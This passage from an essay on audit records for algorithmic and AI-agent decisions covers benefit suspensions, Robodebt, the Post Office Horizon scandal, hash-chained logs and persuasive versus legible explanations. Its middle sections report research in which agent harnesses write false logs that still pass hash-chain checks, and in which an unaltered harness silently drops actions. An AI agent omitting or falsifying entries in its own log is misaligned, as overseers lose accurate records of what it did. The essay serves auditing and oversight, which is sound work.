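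A useful record of the supervisor's part in the decision would start with what he saw. The office should keep the contents of the screen as they stood at 14:02, because the file may have changed by the time an auditor opens it. It should keep the layout too, because a supervisor who sees "HIGH RISK 0.82" in red before he reaches the documents may read them differently from one who sees the score last.

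Software may also have selected what Smith saw. Suppose the woman's file has 46 pages, including two years of rent receipts that match everything she declared, and a program picks out five pages and summarises them. If the receipts aren't among the five, Smith gave his approval without seeing them, but an auditor who later finds them in the file would assume he had considered them. The record therefore needs the exact summary Smith read, a list of the pages the program used and left out, and the version of the program. Generating the summary again later isn't enough, because a language model can write something different from the same documents.

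The record should also show what Smith checked himself. A log can show that he had the tenancy agreement open for ninety seconds, but not that he read it. A note such as "landlord confirmed £640 for June by phone, 13:50" is better evidence, because it contains a fact that wasn't in the summary and that somebody else can verify. A supervisor who had opened nothing could still write "Reviewed and agreed".

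Finally, the record should show whether Smith followed the software's advice, and why. He should have to give a reason even when he agrees with it. If an office asked for reasons only when a supervisor overruled the model, agreeing would be quicker, and the office would have no reasons on record for nearly all its suspensions. "High score" shouldn't count as a reason, since Smith's job is to check whether the score led the office to the right result.

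Some of the evidence about Smith comes from outside this case. If he approved 45 suspensions between 14:00 and 14:15, he spent an average of twenty seconds on each. His managers' instructions also matter, such as a target of sixty cases an hour or a rule that he must get permission to refuse a suspension. In an English court, evidence like this could help settle whether Smith decided anything himself.

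All of this together shows that he had the material, the time and the authority to judge the case, and that he found out something the software hadn't shown him. It can't prove that he thought about the case, but probably no record could.

A drawback of collecting this information is that detailed records of reviewers are also surveillance of staff, who respond to it. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people who manage, build or use algorithmic systems at work. Fifty-eight said that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those thought the change was positive. But 23 reported that employees had tried to resist or evade it. The respondents came from an online panel and were describing their own workplaces, so the figures show that evasion happens but are a poor guide to how common it is. In the housing office, if managers started ranking supervisors by how long they keep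 a file open, supervisors could easily respond by leaving files open while they did something else.

The records should also cover what happens after the approval. Suppose the reviews desk lifts thirty suspensions in a year because caseworkers compared rents from different periods. Each person gets their money back, and each file is closed properly. But unless the desk records its reasons in a form someone can count, nobody will notice that caseworkers keep misreading rule 12. Someone must also be responsible for reading the count and changing the instructions.

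### When a supplier holds the evidence

The office may not have most of these records, because it may not have built the model. In the survey by Chappidi and colleagues, 65% of respondents said people inside the organisation had helped design its systems, but 41% mentioned contractors or consultants, 32% a firm hired to build a custom system, and 30% a general commercial product (respondents could choose several). The benefits office has to explain the suspension to the woman, even though one company knows how it trained the model and another knows where the data came from.

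Cobbe and colleagues cite an Australian case in which an applicant could not get information on how software had calculated rental subsidies, because the third party that owned the system claimed intellectual property protection.

The office should deal with this before it signs the contract. Cobbe and colleagues want buyers to keep the tender, the specification, the acceptance tests and any checks on the supplier, and to secure a way of auditing the supplier or compelling it to provide information. For the fraud model, the contract could require the supplier to hand over the datasheet and model card, announce every new version before it goes live, and keep its logs for at least as long as a claimant can appeal. It should also cover what happens to those logs if the supplier goes out of business. The contract has to specify what the supplier will record as well as who may inspect it, because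 a right to inspect is little use if the supplier never recorded what the office wants to see.

Shared identifiers make it possible to match records across companies. The office knows that it received a score of 0.82 on a particular afternoon, but the supplier may have produced thousands of scores for many customers that day. If the office attaches a random reference number to each request, and every company in the chain stores that number with its log entry, an auditor can follow one case from the letter back to the model version and the data behind the score. The number needn't reveal the woman's name.

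A large department can insist on such terms, but a small council buying a standard product may have to accept the contract it is offered. It can still decline to use a product whose decisions it could not explain.

### Robodebt and the missing legal advice

Evidence held by one part of a government can also fail to reach another. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, the government demanded money from people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, reported on the scheme in July 2023. Except where another source is named, the account below is based on the inquiry's own overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

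The scheme took a person's income for a year or another long period from tax records, divided it evenly between fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had declared. But the law based benefits on what people earned in each fortnight. A person might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then have no work and claim benefits for the other half. Averaging gives her A$1,000 in every fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 each time she claimed. A record of her case could have contained the right tax figure, a correct division and a true statement that she hadn't replied to the department's letter. The error came from the averaging rule, and officials had known about this flaw before the scheme began.

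The Department of Human Services ran the payments and designed the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy. On 7 November 2014 a Social Services official advised colleagues that averaging did "not accord with legislation" and that he couldn't see how anyone would defend the resulting debts in court, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). Social Services' lawyers gave a similar but more cautious opinion. A manager wrote that Social Services would drop the idea and tell Human Services once the final legal advice arrived.

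The Australian broadcaster SBS reported from the inquiry's hearings that a government lawyer's later review had found no evidence that Social Services shared the advice before the scheme started. The advice's conclusion still reached ministers in February 2015, when Human Services sent them a minute reporting Social Services' view that the scheme would need a change in the law. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, signed the minute and agreed that the departments should work on that change.

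By 3 March the proposal for Cabinet did not mention averaging or legal risk. It stated that the scheme needed no legislation and, falsely, that the way of assessing income would stay the same. The Cabinet committee that approved the scheme on 25 March could have stopped it, but the document its members received omitted the reason to do so.

An earlier draft had come with a checklist on which somebody answered "yes" to whether the legal risk had been assessed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found no evidence that anyone had consulted the department's lawyers about that draft or the checklist, although one of the lawyers had raised concerns about inaccurate debts months before. Like an approval recorded only as a name and a time, the "yes" gave reviewers no way to check what had been assessed. SBS reported that Human Services asked for legal advice three times in 2015 but never explicitly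 asked whether averaging was lawful.

The two inquiries differ on who knew that the scheme would still use averaging. The Royal Commission thought it "not credible" that anyone closely involved believed averaging had gone from the proposal. The National Anti-Corruption Commission, which heard witnesses in private over 35 days, reached narrower conclusions in 2026. It found that a Human Services manager had deliberately misled Social Services officials by telling them that the scheme would not use averaging. Of the six people the Royal Commission had referred to it, it cleared four, including Morrison. If an official had tried to write and sign a note in early March 2015 explaining why the law no longer needed to change, either the note would have made much of this easier to settle or the official would have found it very hard to write.

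The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, had a chance to intervene in 2017. According to InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023), one government lawyer recalled telling a senior colleague in January that the arguments for averaging were "weak", and he urged the department to get outside advice. Social Services gave the Ombudsman a new in-house opinion that allowed averaging as a last resort and cited no statute or case. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, officials sent the 2014 opinion and said Human Services had since changed the scheme to address the concerns raised in it.

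That explanation was false. The Royal Commission found that the 2014 instructions to the lawyers would have exposed it, because they described essentially the scheme that later went ahead, but the officials didn't send them. (The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that a deputy secretary at Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman.) The Ombudsman's April 2017 report concluded that the scheme's rules reflected the law, and ministers then cited it as proof that Robodebt was legal.

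Several members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears challenges to benefit decisions, cancelled debts because averaging couldn't prove that a person owed anything. Human Services corrected those cases and carried on with the rest. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, which made them easier to ignore, and people who received a debt notice had almost no way to work out how the department had calculated the amount. In August 2018 a law firm advised in draft that averaging was not permissible. Nobody finalised the draft or acted on it, and the scheme continued for another fifteen months. The government eventually repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people.

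Officials had therefore written down the central legal objection before the scheme started, and others wrote it down again several times afterwards. The objection repeatedly failed to reach people who could act on it, and some of those who did receive it took no action. Records were not generally scarce, since the inquiry received more than 958,000 documents from the government.

Several recommendations in the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) cover what to record about the process behind a decision. Under these recommendations, departments should attach any legal advice on whether a proposal needs new legislation to the versions they send to other agencies and ministers. The proposal's checklist should state what the advice was, which risks it covered and who gave it. If a department leaves legal advice in draft, it should record that decision and the reasons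 within three months. The successor to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal should publish decisions that involve significant points of law.

The government told the National Anti-Corruption Commission in February 2026 that it had implemented the rules on budget proposals. These rules are an improvement, because they would have given ministers the lawyers' 2014 opinion. But the commission accepted Morrison's evidence that the Cabinet committee worked mainly from finance department summaries and paid little attention to attachments. Ministers could therefore still miss an objection in an attachment if the summary doesn't mention it. The rules also cover only legal advice, but the bluntest warning of November 2014 came from a policy official.

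## How can an outsider tell that a record is true and complete?

Suppose the woman's file contains the note "landlord confirmed £640 for June by phone, 13:50". The note is useful evidence if the caseworker made the call, but he could have written the same words without making it. A person or program checking only the file has to reach the same verdict either way. Evidence from outside the file is needed to distinguish the two cases, as with Brandes's falsified dataset record.

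Careful reading does catch clumsy falsehoods, such as a call dated before the claim arrived. It can't catch a consistent one.

The usual technical proposal is to make records hard to alter without detection. This is worth doing, but it addresses a narrower problem than people often assume.

### Five log entries for six emails

Suppose the benefits office also uses an AI agent to write to landlords about rents. An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act without step-by-step instructions. One morning the agent sends six emails, but its log lists only five.

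The office protects the log with a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short string of fixed length, which works as a fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, changing one comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second text that matches the fingerprint of the first. In a chain, the fingerprint of each entry also covers the fingerprint of the entry before it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, calculates it like this:

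fingerprint of entry *n* = SHA-256(fingerprint of entry *n* − 1, the number *n*, the contents of entry *n*)

SHA-256 is a standard hash function whose output people usually write as 64 characters. The fingerprints below are invented and much shorter.

| Entry | Contents | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:02, email to landlord A | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 09:05, email to landlord B | 7c1e | a94d |
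| 3 | 09:08, email to landlord C | a94d | 03bf |
| 4 | 09:14, email to landlord E | 03bf | e620 |
| 5 | 09:17, email to landlord F | e620 | 58d7 |

An auditor checks the chain from the top, recalculating each fingerprint and comparing it with the stored one. If somebody has changed the recipient in entry 2, the new contents give a different fingerprint, say 1f60, which doesn't match the stored a94d. The forger can replace a94d with 1f60, but the fingerprint of entry 3 depends on a94d, so entry 3 then fails the check. To hide the change, he has to recalculate the fingerprint of every later entry.

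Someone with full control of the log can do that in moments. Giving the latest fingerprint, 58d7, to an outsider every evening makes the rewrite detectable, because the rewritten chain would end in a different fingerprint. This outside copy, called an anchor, also reveals whether someone has cut entry 5 off the end. The chain alone can't reveal this, because the four remaining entries still form a valid chain. *aiAuthZ* acknowledges that without an anchor, nobody can detect that a privileged user has rewritten the whole log. *AuditWeave* (2026), a similar design for AI-assisted work, has the same weakness and leaves anchoring to future work.

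With an anchor, the chain proves that nobody has changed, reordered or removed these five entries since the outsider received the fingerprint. But it can't reveal that the agent also emailed landlord D at 09:11, because the software never wrote an entry for that email. Entries are numbered as they are stored, so the numbers still run from 1 to 5 without a gap, and every fingerprint matches, including the anchor.

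The log therefore has integrity, because nobody has altered it, but it lacks completeness, because something that belongs in it is missing. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a log with chained entries and outside anchors, and lists completeness as a non-goal. *AuditWeave* assumes that the software records events honestly. *Auditable Agents* (2026) puts signed logs at the top of a four-level scale of integrity, above hash-chained logs, append-only logs and logs with no protection. But digital signatures don't ensure completeness either, because a signature shows who vouches for the entries, and anyone can sign an incomplete log.

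Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this on a harness, the program that passes messages between an AI model and its tools and also writes the log. They added a hash chain to the log, then made the harness write a false log in 28 runs. It left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never produced in the other 14. The log passed the chain's verification all 28 times. This result follows from how hash chains work, so the test is more a demonstration than a discovery.

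Their more worrying result came from a harness they had not altered. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, accepts one action per turn. When a model requested three at once, SWE-agent rejected the request, prompted the model again, and saved neither the request nor the rejection. Unsaved rejections, for this reason or one other, left gaps in 19 of the 28 logs SWE-agent wrote with one company's model. Nobody intended to deceive anyone, and nothing in the logs suggested that anything was missing.

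Dai and colleagues judged that just 33 of 365 unaltered logs would mislead a reader, and nearly all of these came from SWE-agent. But a reader with only the log could not tell which logs were misleading.

Dai and colleagues tested whether attentive readers could spot a false log. They changed one item in each of 115 logs and refined the changes until a strong model, shown both versions side by side, could pick out the altered one no better than chance. They then gave single logs to three AI models and to groups of three people.

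| Reader | Altered logs called altered | Clean logs called altered | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% | 43 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 29 |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% | 27 |

Gemini found the most alterations, but it also wrongly flagged two in five clean logs, so it was hardly better than Claude at telling altered logs from clean ones. The models also overstated the support for their evidence. They had to quote the passages behind their answers and mark which ones had support beyond the agent's own words. The share they marked as supported was 18 to 55 percentage points higher than the share a mechanical check found.

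### A record somebody else wrote

The missing email would have appeared in the office mail server's own list of deliveries. Dai and colleagues built a more thorough version of that list. Their test environment logged every message between the harness and the model, every program the harness started and every file it changed, and stored this ledger where the harness couldn't write to it. They then compared the ledger with the harness's own log. Anything found only in the ledger had been omitted from the log, and anything found only in the log had been invented or changed.

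The comparison detected all 28 false logs that the hash chain had passed. In a later test, with every rule fixed before the runs began, it detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean logs.

An earlier test caught 109 of 115 alterations, but the rules that the researchers had named beforehand also flagged 37 of 115 clean logs, mostly because of one harmless condition. The researchers reduced these false alarms to one by adding further exceptions, some of which they wrote after reading the logs. An auditor who meets an unfamiliar log format should probably expect similar false alarms at first. The experiments also covered only five harnesses and programming tasks of no more than seven minutes, which are very different from the work of a benefits office.

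The outside record has to be independent of the false one. In one test, researchers had a harness change "failed" to "passed" in the results of a software check before showing them to the model. The ledger of messages then contained the same false result as the log. But the ledger had separately captured the exit code, a number that a program returns when it finishes, and this exposed the false result in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide.

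Whoever runs the ledger could falsify that too. Dai and colleagues checked their ledger against the model supplier's copies of 708 model calls, and every one matched. They could do this only because the supplier stores such copies.

The caseworker's note can be checked the same way. The office's telephone system may list a four-minute call to the landlord's number at 13:50. That would confirm the call but not what was said, so an auditor would still have to ask the landlord. The woman's tenancy agreement, letters and bank statements could also help, since nobody at the office wrote them. But she can compare them with the file only if the office shows it to her.

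### Agreeing the test before opening the files

Even when its records are complete, an organisation can dispute what it promised. Suppose a firm tells its clients that a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. An auditor then finds an email that somebody approved by clicking "OK" in a chat window, without seeing the attachment. The firm and the auditor could disagree about whether that counts as approval.

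Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, propose settling such questions in advance. They adapt the conditions that professional auditors check before accepting a job. On their definition, a claim is auditable only when four things are fixed before anyone reaches a verdict:

- the policy, including its version;
- the actions and the period that the claim covers;
- the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one;
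- the rule for reaching a verdict.

The verdict can be *supported*, *contradicted* or *undecidable*. If it is undecidable, the auditor names the missing record.

The firm's claim about emails has none of the four, so Zhao and colleagues rewrite it to cover March 2026. Under version 3 of an invented policy, each email the agent sends outside the firm with an attachment needs a grant, which is a permission stored on a separate authorisation server. The grant must name the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint, and a signed-in person must approve it before the email goes out. An auditor will compare the agent's own log, the server's list of grants, and the delivery list of the mail gateway that all outgoing email must pass through.

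They then work through four emails.

| What the records show | Finding |
|---|---|
| The server has a grant approved at 10:02:11. The gateway delivered the email at 10:02:15, and the recipient and attachment match. | This email met the policy |
| The agent's log has a confirmation from the chat window. The gateway delivered the email, but the server's complete list has no grant for it. | This email broke the policy, so the whole claim is contradicted |
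| The agent's log names no grant, and the firm lost the server's list for that hour while moving data. | Undecidable for this email |
| The gateway shows a fourth email from the agent's account, but the agent's signed log lists only three. Other people may use the account. | Undecidable for this email |

The lost list is a failure of record-keeping. Reporting it as a missing approval would be a mistake, because somebody may well have approved that email. To show what sent the fourth email, the gateway would need to record which program connected to it. The benefits office has the same problem with its unlogged email to landlord D. If anybody else can use that account, the mail server's list doesn't prove that the agent sent the email.

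A single email without a grant contradicts the claim, but supporting it requires evidence about every email in March. Zhao and colleagues give a short proof that the agent's own log can never supply this evidence. The proof compares two versions of March. In one, the agent sent two emails, both with grants, and logged both. In the other, it also sent a third email without a grant and left it out of the log. The claim is true only in the first version, but the log is the same in both. Any rule that uses only the log must therefore give the same answer for both, so it can't safely return "supported" or "contradicted". Hash chains and signatures don't help, because they would also be the same for both logs.

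The rewritten claim is narrower than what the firm told its clients. It leaves out emails without attachments and allows one approval to cover a batch of documents for the same recipient. That may be sensible, since people who must approve every email separately may stop reading them. But a client who hears that an auditor "supported" the claim should ask to see the rewritten version. The records also can't show what the approver understood, a limit that Zhao and colleagues list.

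The paper does not test the method. The firm and its records are invented, and nobody has yet measured whether auditors who use the method reach correct verdicts. The proof also assumes that the party under audit may leave out actions but never records one that didn't happen, an assumption that doesn't hold for real records.

### Why courts believed Horizon

The British Post Office prosecuted people over losses that had never happened. Its branches kept their accounts on Horizon, a Fujitsu computer system. When a branch had less cash than Horizon calculated, the Post Office held the subpostmaster, the self-employed person running the branch, responsible. Between 1999 and 2015, courts wrongly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud or false accounting based on Horizon's figures.

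Part of the reason was a rule of evidence. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament then repealed that requirement, and courts went back to presuming that a computer had worked unless there was evidence otherwise. A subpostmaster who blamed Horizon therefore had to find evidence of a fault in a system she couldn't inspect.

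The organisations that had such evidence did not volunteer it. Computer Weekly's *Post Office scandal inquiry to publish first findings this summer* reports that the public inquiry's hearings revealed that the Post Office knew Horizon had bugs when it introduced the system. Prosecution witnesses changed their statements when the Post Office prompted them, and lawyers hid evidence that would have made prosecutions unsafe. The inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, was slightly more cautious about the Post Office in his first findings, in 2025. He found that Fujitsu employees knew about "bugs, errors and defects" and that Post Office officials should have known, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*.

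In 2019, in a civil case brought by 555 subpostmasters, the High Court found that Horizon contained faults that could create shortfalls in branch accounts. The judge, Mr Justice Fraser, relied heavily on records that Fujitsu's engineers had written for their own use, including a log of known errors that the Post Office had at first resisted handing over. A former Fujitsu engineer also testified that staff could change a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. The Post Office had publicly denied that this was possible.

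One of the faults described in the judgment shows how an entry could look genuine but be false. A subpostmaster received £8,000 in cash and, when the screen didn't respond, pressed Enter several more times. Horizon recorded four deliveries of £8,000, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short. A hash chain over those entries would have verified, because nobody had altered them. The sender's record of a single delivery would have exposed the error.

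The engineers' log was decisive because the engineers needed an accurate list of faults to do their jobs and had no reason to make Horizon look reliable to a court. But it was still Fujitsu's own document, and the subpostmasters obtained it only through a large and expensive lawsuit, years after most of the convictions.

The first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's report covers the human impact and redress. The inquiry's full account of who knew what, and when, was still unfinished at the end of 2025, according to its *End of year newsletter* (2025). Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* put the earliest publication date at September 2026.

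### Entries made at the time

A note that the caseworker wrote at 13:55 about a call at 13:50 deserves more trust than one he wrote after the woman appealed, because at 13:55 he didn't yet know what he would have to defend. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports guidance that records of AI agents' work should likewise be created at the time of each event, not reconstructed after the whole job is finished.

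But a note's author could also have made up the time on it. To prevent this, the office can send the note's fingerprint to an outside time-stamping service, which returns a signed statement of when it arrived. The caseworker then can't write the note in October and pass it off as September's, though he could still have written something false in September.

Laboratories that develop and test medicines follow a fuller set of principles called ALCOA. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration expect data to be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. "Legible" here means only that people can read the entry and will still be able to years later. A longer version, ALCOA+, adds complete, consistent, enduring and available.

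For the caseworker's note, this means that he puts his name on it and writes it during or just after the call, and that the office keeps the original even if somebody later makes a tidier copy. If he corrects £640 to £740, both figures should stay visible, along with the time of the correction and his reason.

Suppose a laboratory technician tests a batch of tablets three times, gets two failures and a pass, and files only the pass. The filed result is accurate, original and signed, but it is badly misleading because the record is incomplete. An inspector can find the failures if the testing machine logs every run. ALCOA describes good data, but the inspector still needs that log, or another record the technician didn't write, to check whether the data are good.

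### Running the calculation again

An auditor can test some records by repeating the work. If the office kept the woman's inputs and version 3.2 of the fraud model, anyone can run the model again and see whether it returns 0.82. Zhao and colleagues give a small example with their own tool, which scores methods for spotting AI agents that have more permissions than they need. They fixed the version of every piece of software the tool depends on, and a rerun reproduced the published output character for character.

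The rerun proves that this model turns these inputs into 0.82, but not that the inputs are accurate. If the landlord's return were false, the model would still give 0.82. Robodebt's averaging would have passed the same test, because anyone could have repeated the divisions and got the same wrong debts.

Replay is harder with language models, which usually choose each word partly at random, so a rerun can differ from an accurate record. Nobody can exactly repeat the runs of Dai and colleagues' AI agents, so the researchers published the saved logs for others to examine and relied on the supplier's stored copies to confirm what the model had produced.

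If nobody stored the output, an auditor can still test the record by running the model many times. Suppose that, according to the record, a model read the file and found no conflict between the two rents. The auditor runs it 100 times, and it reports a conflict every time. If the model missed the conflict in at least 3% of runs, the chance of no misses in 100 runs would be at most 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. The record is therefore suspicious, but the original output could have been a rare one. The calculation assumes that the supplier still offers the same version of the model with the same settings.

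### Writing for the file

All these checks have a drawback that grows as they succeed, because people who know that someone will judge them by their records start to write for that reader. Chappidi and colleagues call the wider process "accountability capture", in which organisations rearrange work to produce the records that accountability requires, and people then adapt to the recording. They mention office workers who met attendance rules by tapping their entry card and going home. Amazon responded by counting only visits of at least two hours.

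Their survey is the main evidence on how this affects records of algorithmic systems. They recruited 400 people with software development experience and invited those who worked with or managed algorithmic systems to continue, stopping once they had 100 complete responses. The respondents came from 21 countries, and most had no more than five years' experience.

Most respondents who had seen record-keeping change their organisation welcomed the change. Among those who described the changes, seven mentioned better compliance, five employee wellbeing, four efficiency and one fairness. One respondent wrote that colleagues had become more careful about recording orders and customer details. These are impressions, and the survey didn't measure whether the records had become more accurate.

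The 23 who reported resistance or evasion described much of it in mild terms, such as colleagues who were reluctant to comply or weren't good with the technology. In one more serious account, employees had changed information in bulk so that it met their performance targets, then changed it back after the audit. Brandes goes slightly too far in citing the survey as evidence that some respondents described falsified records, because Chappidi and colleagues list outright falsification among the things people *may* do, and the bulk changes are the only concrete case they quote. The motive is easy to see, though, since 47% of respondents said their organisations used the records to monitor or improve staff performance.

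A hash chain with an outside anchor would detect the bulk changes, because they altered existing entries. It wouldn't detect an employee delaying an entry, choosing the more favorable of two categories, or never recording an awkward event.

There is some truth to the objection that asking for fuller records just produces more convincing false ones. A caseworker who must write a reason for every suspension will soon learn which reasons supervisors accept, and Brandes concedes that a more explicit record gives people more to falsify.

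It also gives others more to check. If a caseworker invents a call to a landlord, with a figure and a time, someone can expose it by telephoning the landlord. The office can make detection likely without checking every file. If 5% of its files contain an invented call and an auditor checks 50 at random, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, assuming the auditor detects every invented call in those files.

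This reply works for events, because they leave evidence with other people, but it works much less well for reasons. A telephone log can show that the caseworker rang the landlord, but not whether he stopped the payment because of the difference in rents or only gave that reason because he expected his supervisor to accept it.

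## How does a legible explanation differ from a persuasive one?

A persuasive explanation makes readers more likely to accept a decision whether or not it is right, while a legible one makes them more likely to accept right decisions and reject wrong ones. For example, a caseworker who has learned which reasons his supervisor accepts will tend to write those reasons, and the supervisor will tend to agree. That agreement is evidence that the decision was right only if the supervisor would have rejected a bad one.

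Here are two summaries that the supervisor might read before he approves the woman's suspension:

- "The landlord's records contradict the declared rent by £140 a month. Rule 12 allows a suspension where two documents give different rents."
- "Landlord's return: £640 a month for the year to 31 March. Tenancy agreement: £780 a month from 1 June. Rule 12 allows a suspension only if the two rents are for the same period."

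Every figure in both summaries is accurate. He would probably approve the suspension after reading the summary without dates and refuse it after reading the one with dates. But if both documents had covered June, he would have approved it either way and been right. An office that tests its explanations only on sound decisions will therefore never notice the difference.

### One hundred recommendations

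Suppose the fraud model recommends 100 suspensions, 80 of them right and 20 wrong (the numbers are invented). Three equally able groups of reviewers judge all 100, with each group getting a different kind of explanation.

| Explanation | Right ones accepted (of 80) | Wrong ones accepted (of 20) | Wrong ones caught | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 10 | 10 | 70 |
| Persuasive | 76 | 18 | 2 | 78 |
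| Legible | 72 | 4 | 16 | 88 |

With the persuasive text, reviewers catch only 2 of the 20 wrong suspensions, down from 10 with no explanation. Their correct verdicts still rise from 70 to 78, but only because right recommendations outnumber wrong ones by four to one. Someone who accepted all 100 without reading them would do better, with 80 correct.

The reviewers are there to catch the 20 wrong suspensions, which they can't do if they are persuaded to accept everything. Even if accepting everything beats unaided review, the office could get the same result for less money by abolishing the review and letting the model decide.

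The two kinds of mistake also do different amounts of harm. If a wrong suspension is three times as harmful as a missed fraud, as the office's threshold implied, the total harm is 50 with no explanation (10 × 3 + 20), 58 with the persuasive text and 20 with the legible one. The persuasive text does more harm than no explanation whenever a wrong suspension is more than twice as harmful as a missed fraud.

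Psychologists use a statistic called d′ ("d prime") to measure how well someone tells two kinds of thing apart. They take the share of right items a reader accepts and the share of wrong items the reader accepts, convert each to a z-score (its position on a bell curve), and subtract the second from the first. A share of 50% has a z-score of 0, 84% is about 1, and 16% is about −1.

d′ = z(share of right items accepted) − z(share of wrong items accepted)

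- No explanation: z(0.75) − z(0.50) = 0.67 − 0 = 0.67
- Persuasive: z(0.95) − z(0.90) = 1.64 − 1.28 = 0.36
- Legible: z(0.90) − z(0.20) = 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12

The formula assumes that each recommendation gives the reviewer some impression of how sound it is, and that the reviewer accepts it if that impression is above a threshold. These impressions form two overlapping bell curves, one for right recommendations and one for wrong ones, with the right ones higher on average. The distance between the centres of the curves is d′, which doesn't depend on the threshold. If the persuasive text had only lowered the threshold, d′ would have stayed at 0.67, and reviewers who accepted 95% of the right recommendations would have accepted about 17 of the 20 wrong ones. They accepted 18, so the text also made right and wrong recommendations slightly harder to tell apart.

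With so few wrong items, though, one verdict can change the result a lot. If reviewers had accepted 17 wrong recommendations with the persuasive text, d′ would have been 0.61. An office testing its explanations this way would need far more than 20 wrong decisions, and would have to know they were wrong.

### A reason with nothing in it

An explanation can raise acceptance even when it contains no information. *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) is the classic demonstration. An experimenter approached 120 adults at a university photocopier, just before they put in their money, and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and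 big if the experimenter had more.

| | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour: share who agreed | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Big favour: share who agreed | 24% | 24% | 42% |

For a small favour, the empty reason worked as well as the real one, but for a big favour only the real reason seemed to help. Langer and her co-authors concluded that people respond to the familiar form of a request plus a reason, and consider the content only when agreeing would inconvenience them.

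This is worrying for the benefits office, because when a supervisor agrees with a suspension, the tenant bears almost all the consequences. A stock phrase such as "in line with regulations" may persuade the supervisor much as "because I have to make copies" persuaded people at the photocopier.

The evidence is weaker than the study's fame suggests. The small-favour groups had 15 or 16 people each, so the effect is the difference between 9 of 15 people complying and 14 of 15. An exact test on those two groups alone gives about an 8% probability of so large a difference by chance, though the published test, which pooled the empty and real reasons, did reach the usual 5% standard. One of the two experimenters also knew the hypothesis. *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, counts 1,514 citations of the study, some of them quite uncritical.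 It also cites a partial replication, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (Folkes, 1985), whose first study, of 82 people, found that compliance varied with the kind of reason the experimenter gave.

Nobody at the photocopier was judging whether a claim was true, either. The experiment shows that people can get a small favour by giving an empty reason. This makes it plausible, but does not show, that they can get a supervisor's approval the same way.

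### Balanced verifiability

In April 2026 Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, proposed a measure for the explanations that language models attach to their answers. A rater, who can be a person or another model, judges whether an answer is correct, once from the answer alone and once with the explanation. The verdicts on the answer alone sort the answers into four cells:

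- *FP* (false positive): the answer is wrong, but the rater accepted it;
- *TN* (true negative): the answer is wrong, and the rater rejected it;
- *FN* (false negative): the answer is right, but the rater rejected it;
- *TP* (true positive): the answer is right, and the rater accepted it.

For each cell, *v* is the share of verdicts that are correct once the rater has the explanation. Balanced verifiability is the plain average:

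*v*(bal) = ¼ × (*v*(FP) + *v*(TN) + *v*(FN) + *v*(TP))

Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. A rater who accepts every answer also scores 0.5, however often the model is right, because they score 0 in both wrong-answer cells and 1 in both right-answer cells. Sorting by the earlier verdict prevents an explanation from being credited for answers the rater could already judge without help.

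Suppose that, across the 100 recommendations, the persuasive text only turns rejections into acceptances and the legible text only corrects mistakes.

| Cell | Cases | Correct with persuasive text | Correct with legible text |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP: wrong, accepted | 10 | 0 (0.0) | 6 (0.6) |
| TN: wrong, rejected | 10 | 2 (0.2) | 10 (1.0) |
| FN: right, rejected | 20 | 16 (0.8) | 12 (0.6) |
| TP: right, accepted | 60 | 60 (1.0) | 60 (1.0) |
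| Balanced verifiability | | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The persuasive text scores no better than guessing, even though it raised the number of correct verdicts.

### Errors that get harder to catch

Zhu and colleagues used the measure to track a small open model, Tulu 3.1, through its training. Developers usually start with a base model that has learned to predict text and train it on example answers. Next comes preference training, which uses pairs of answers to make the model more likely to write the kind that people or other models preferred. The table shows the results on grade-school math problems.

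| Stage | Answers correct | FP | TN | FN | TP | Balanced verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 32% | 0.703 | 0.897 | 0.633 | 0.716 | 0.737 |
| After example answers | 66% | 0.717 | 0.872 | 0.872 | 0.955 | 0.854 |
| After preference training | 82% | 0.602 | 0.824 | 0.889 | 0.977 | 0.823 |
| Finished model | 88% | 0.656 | 0.830 | 0.897 | 0.974 | 0.839 |

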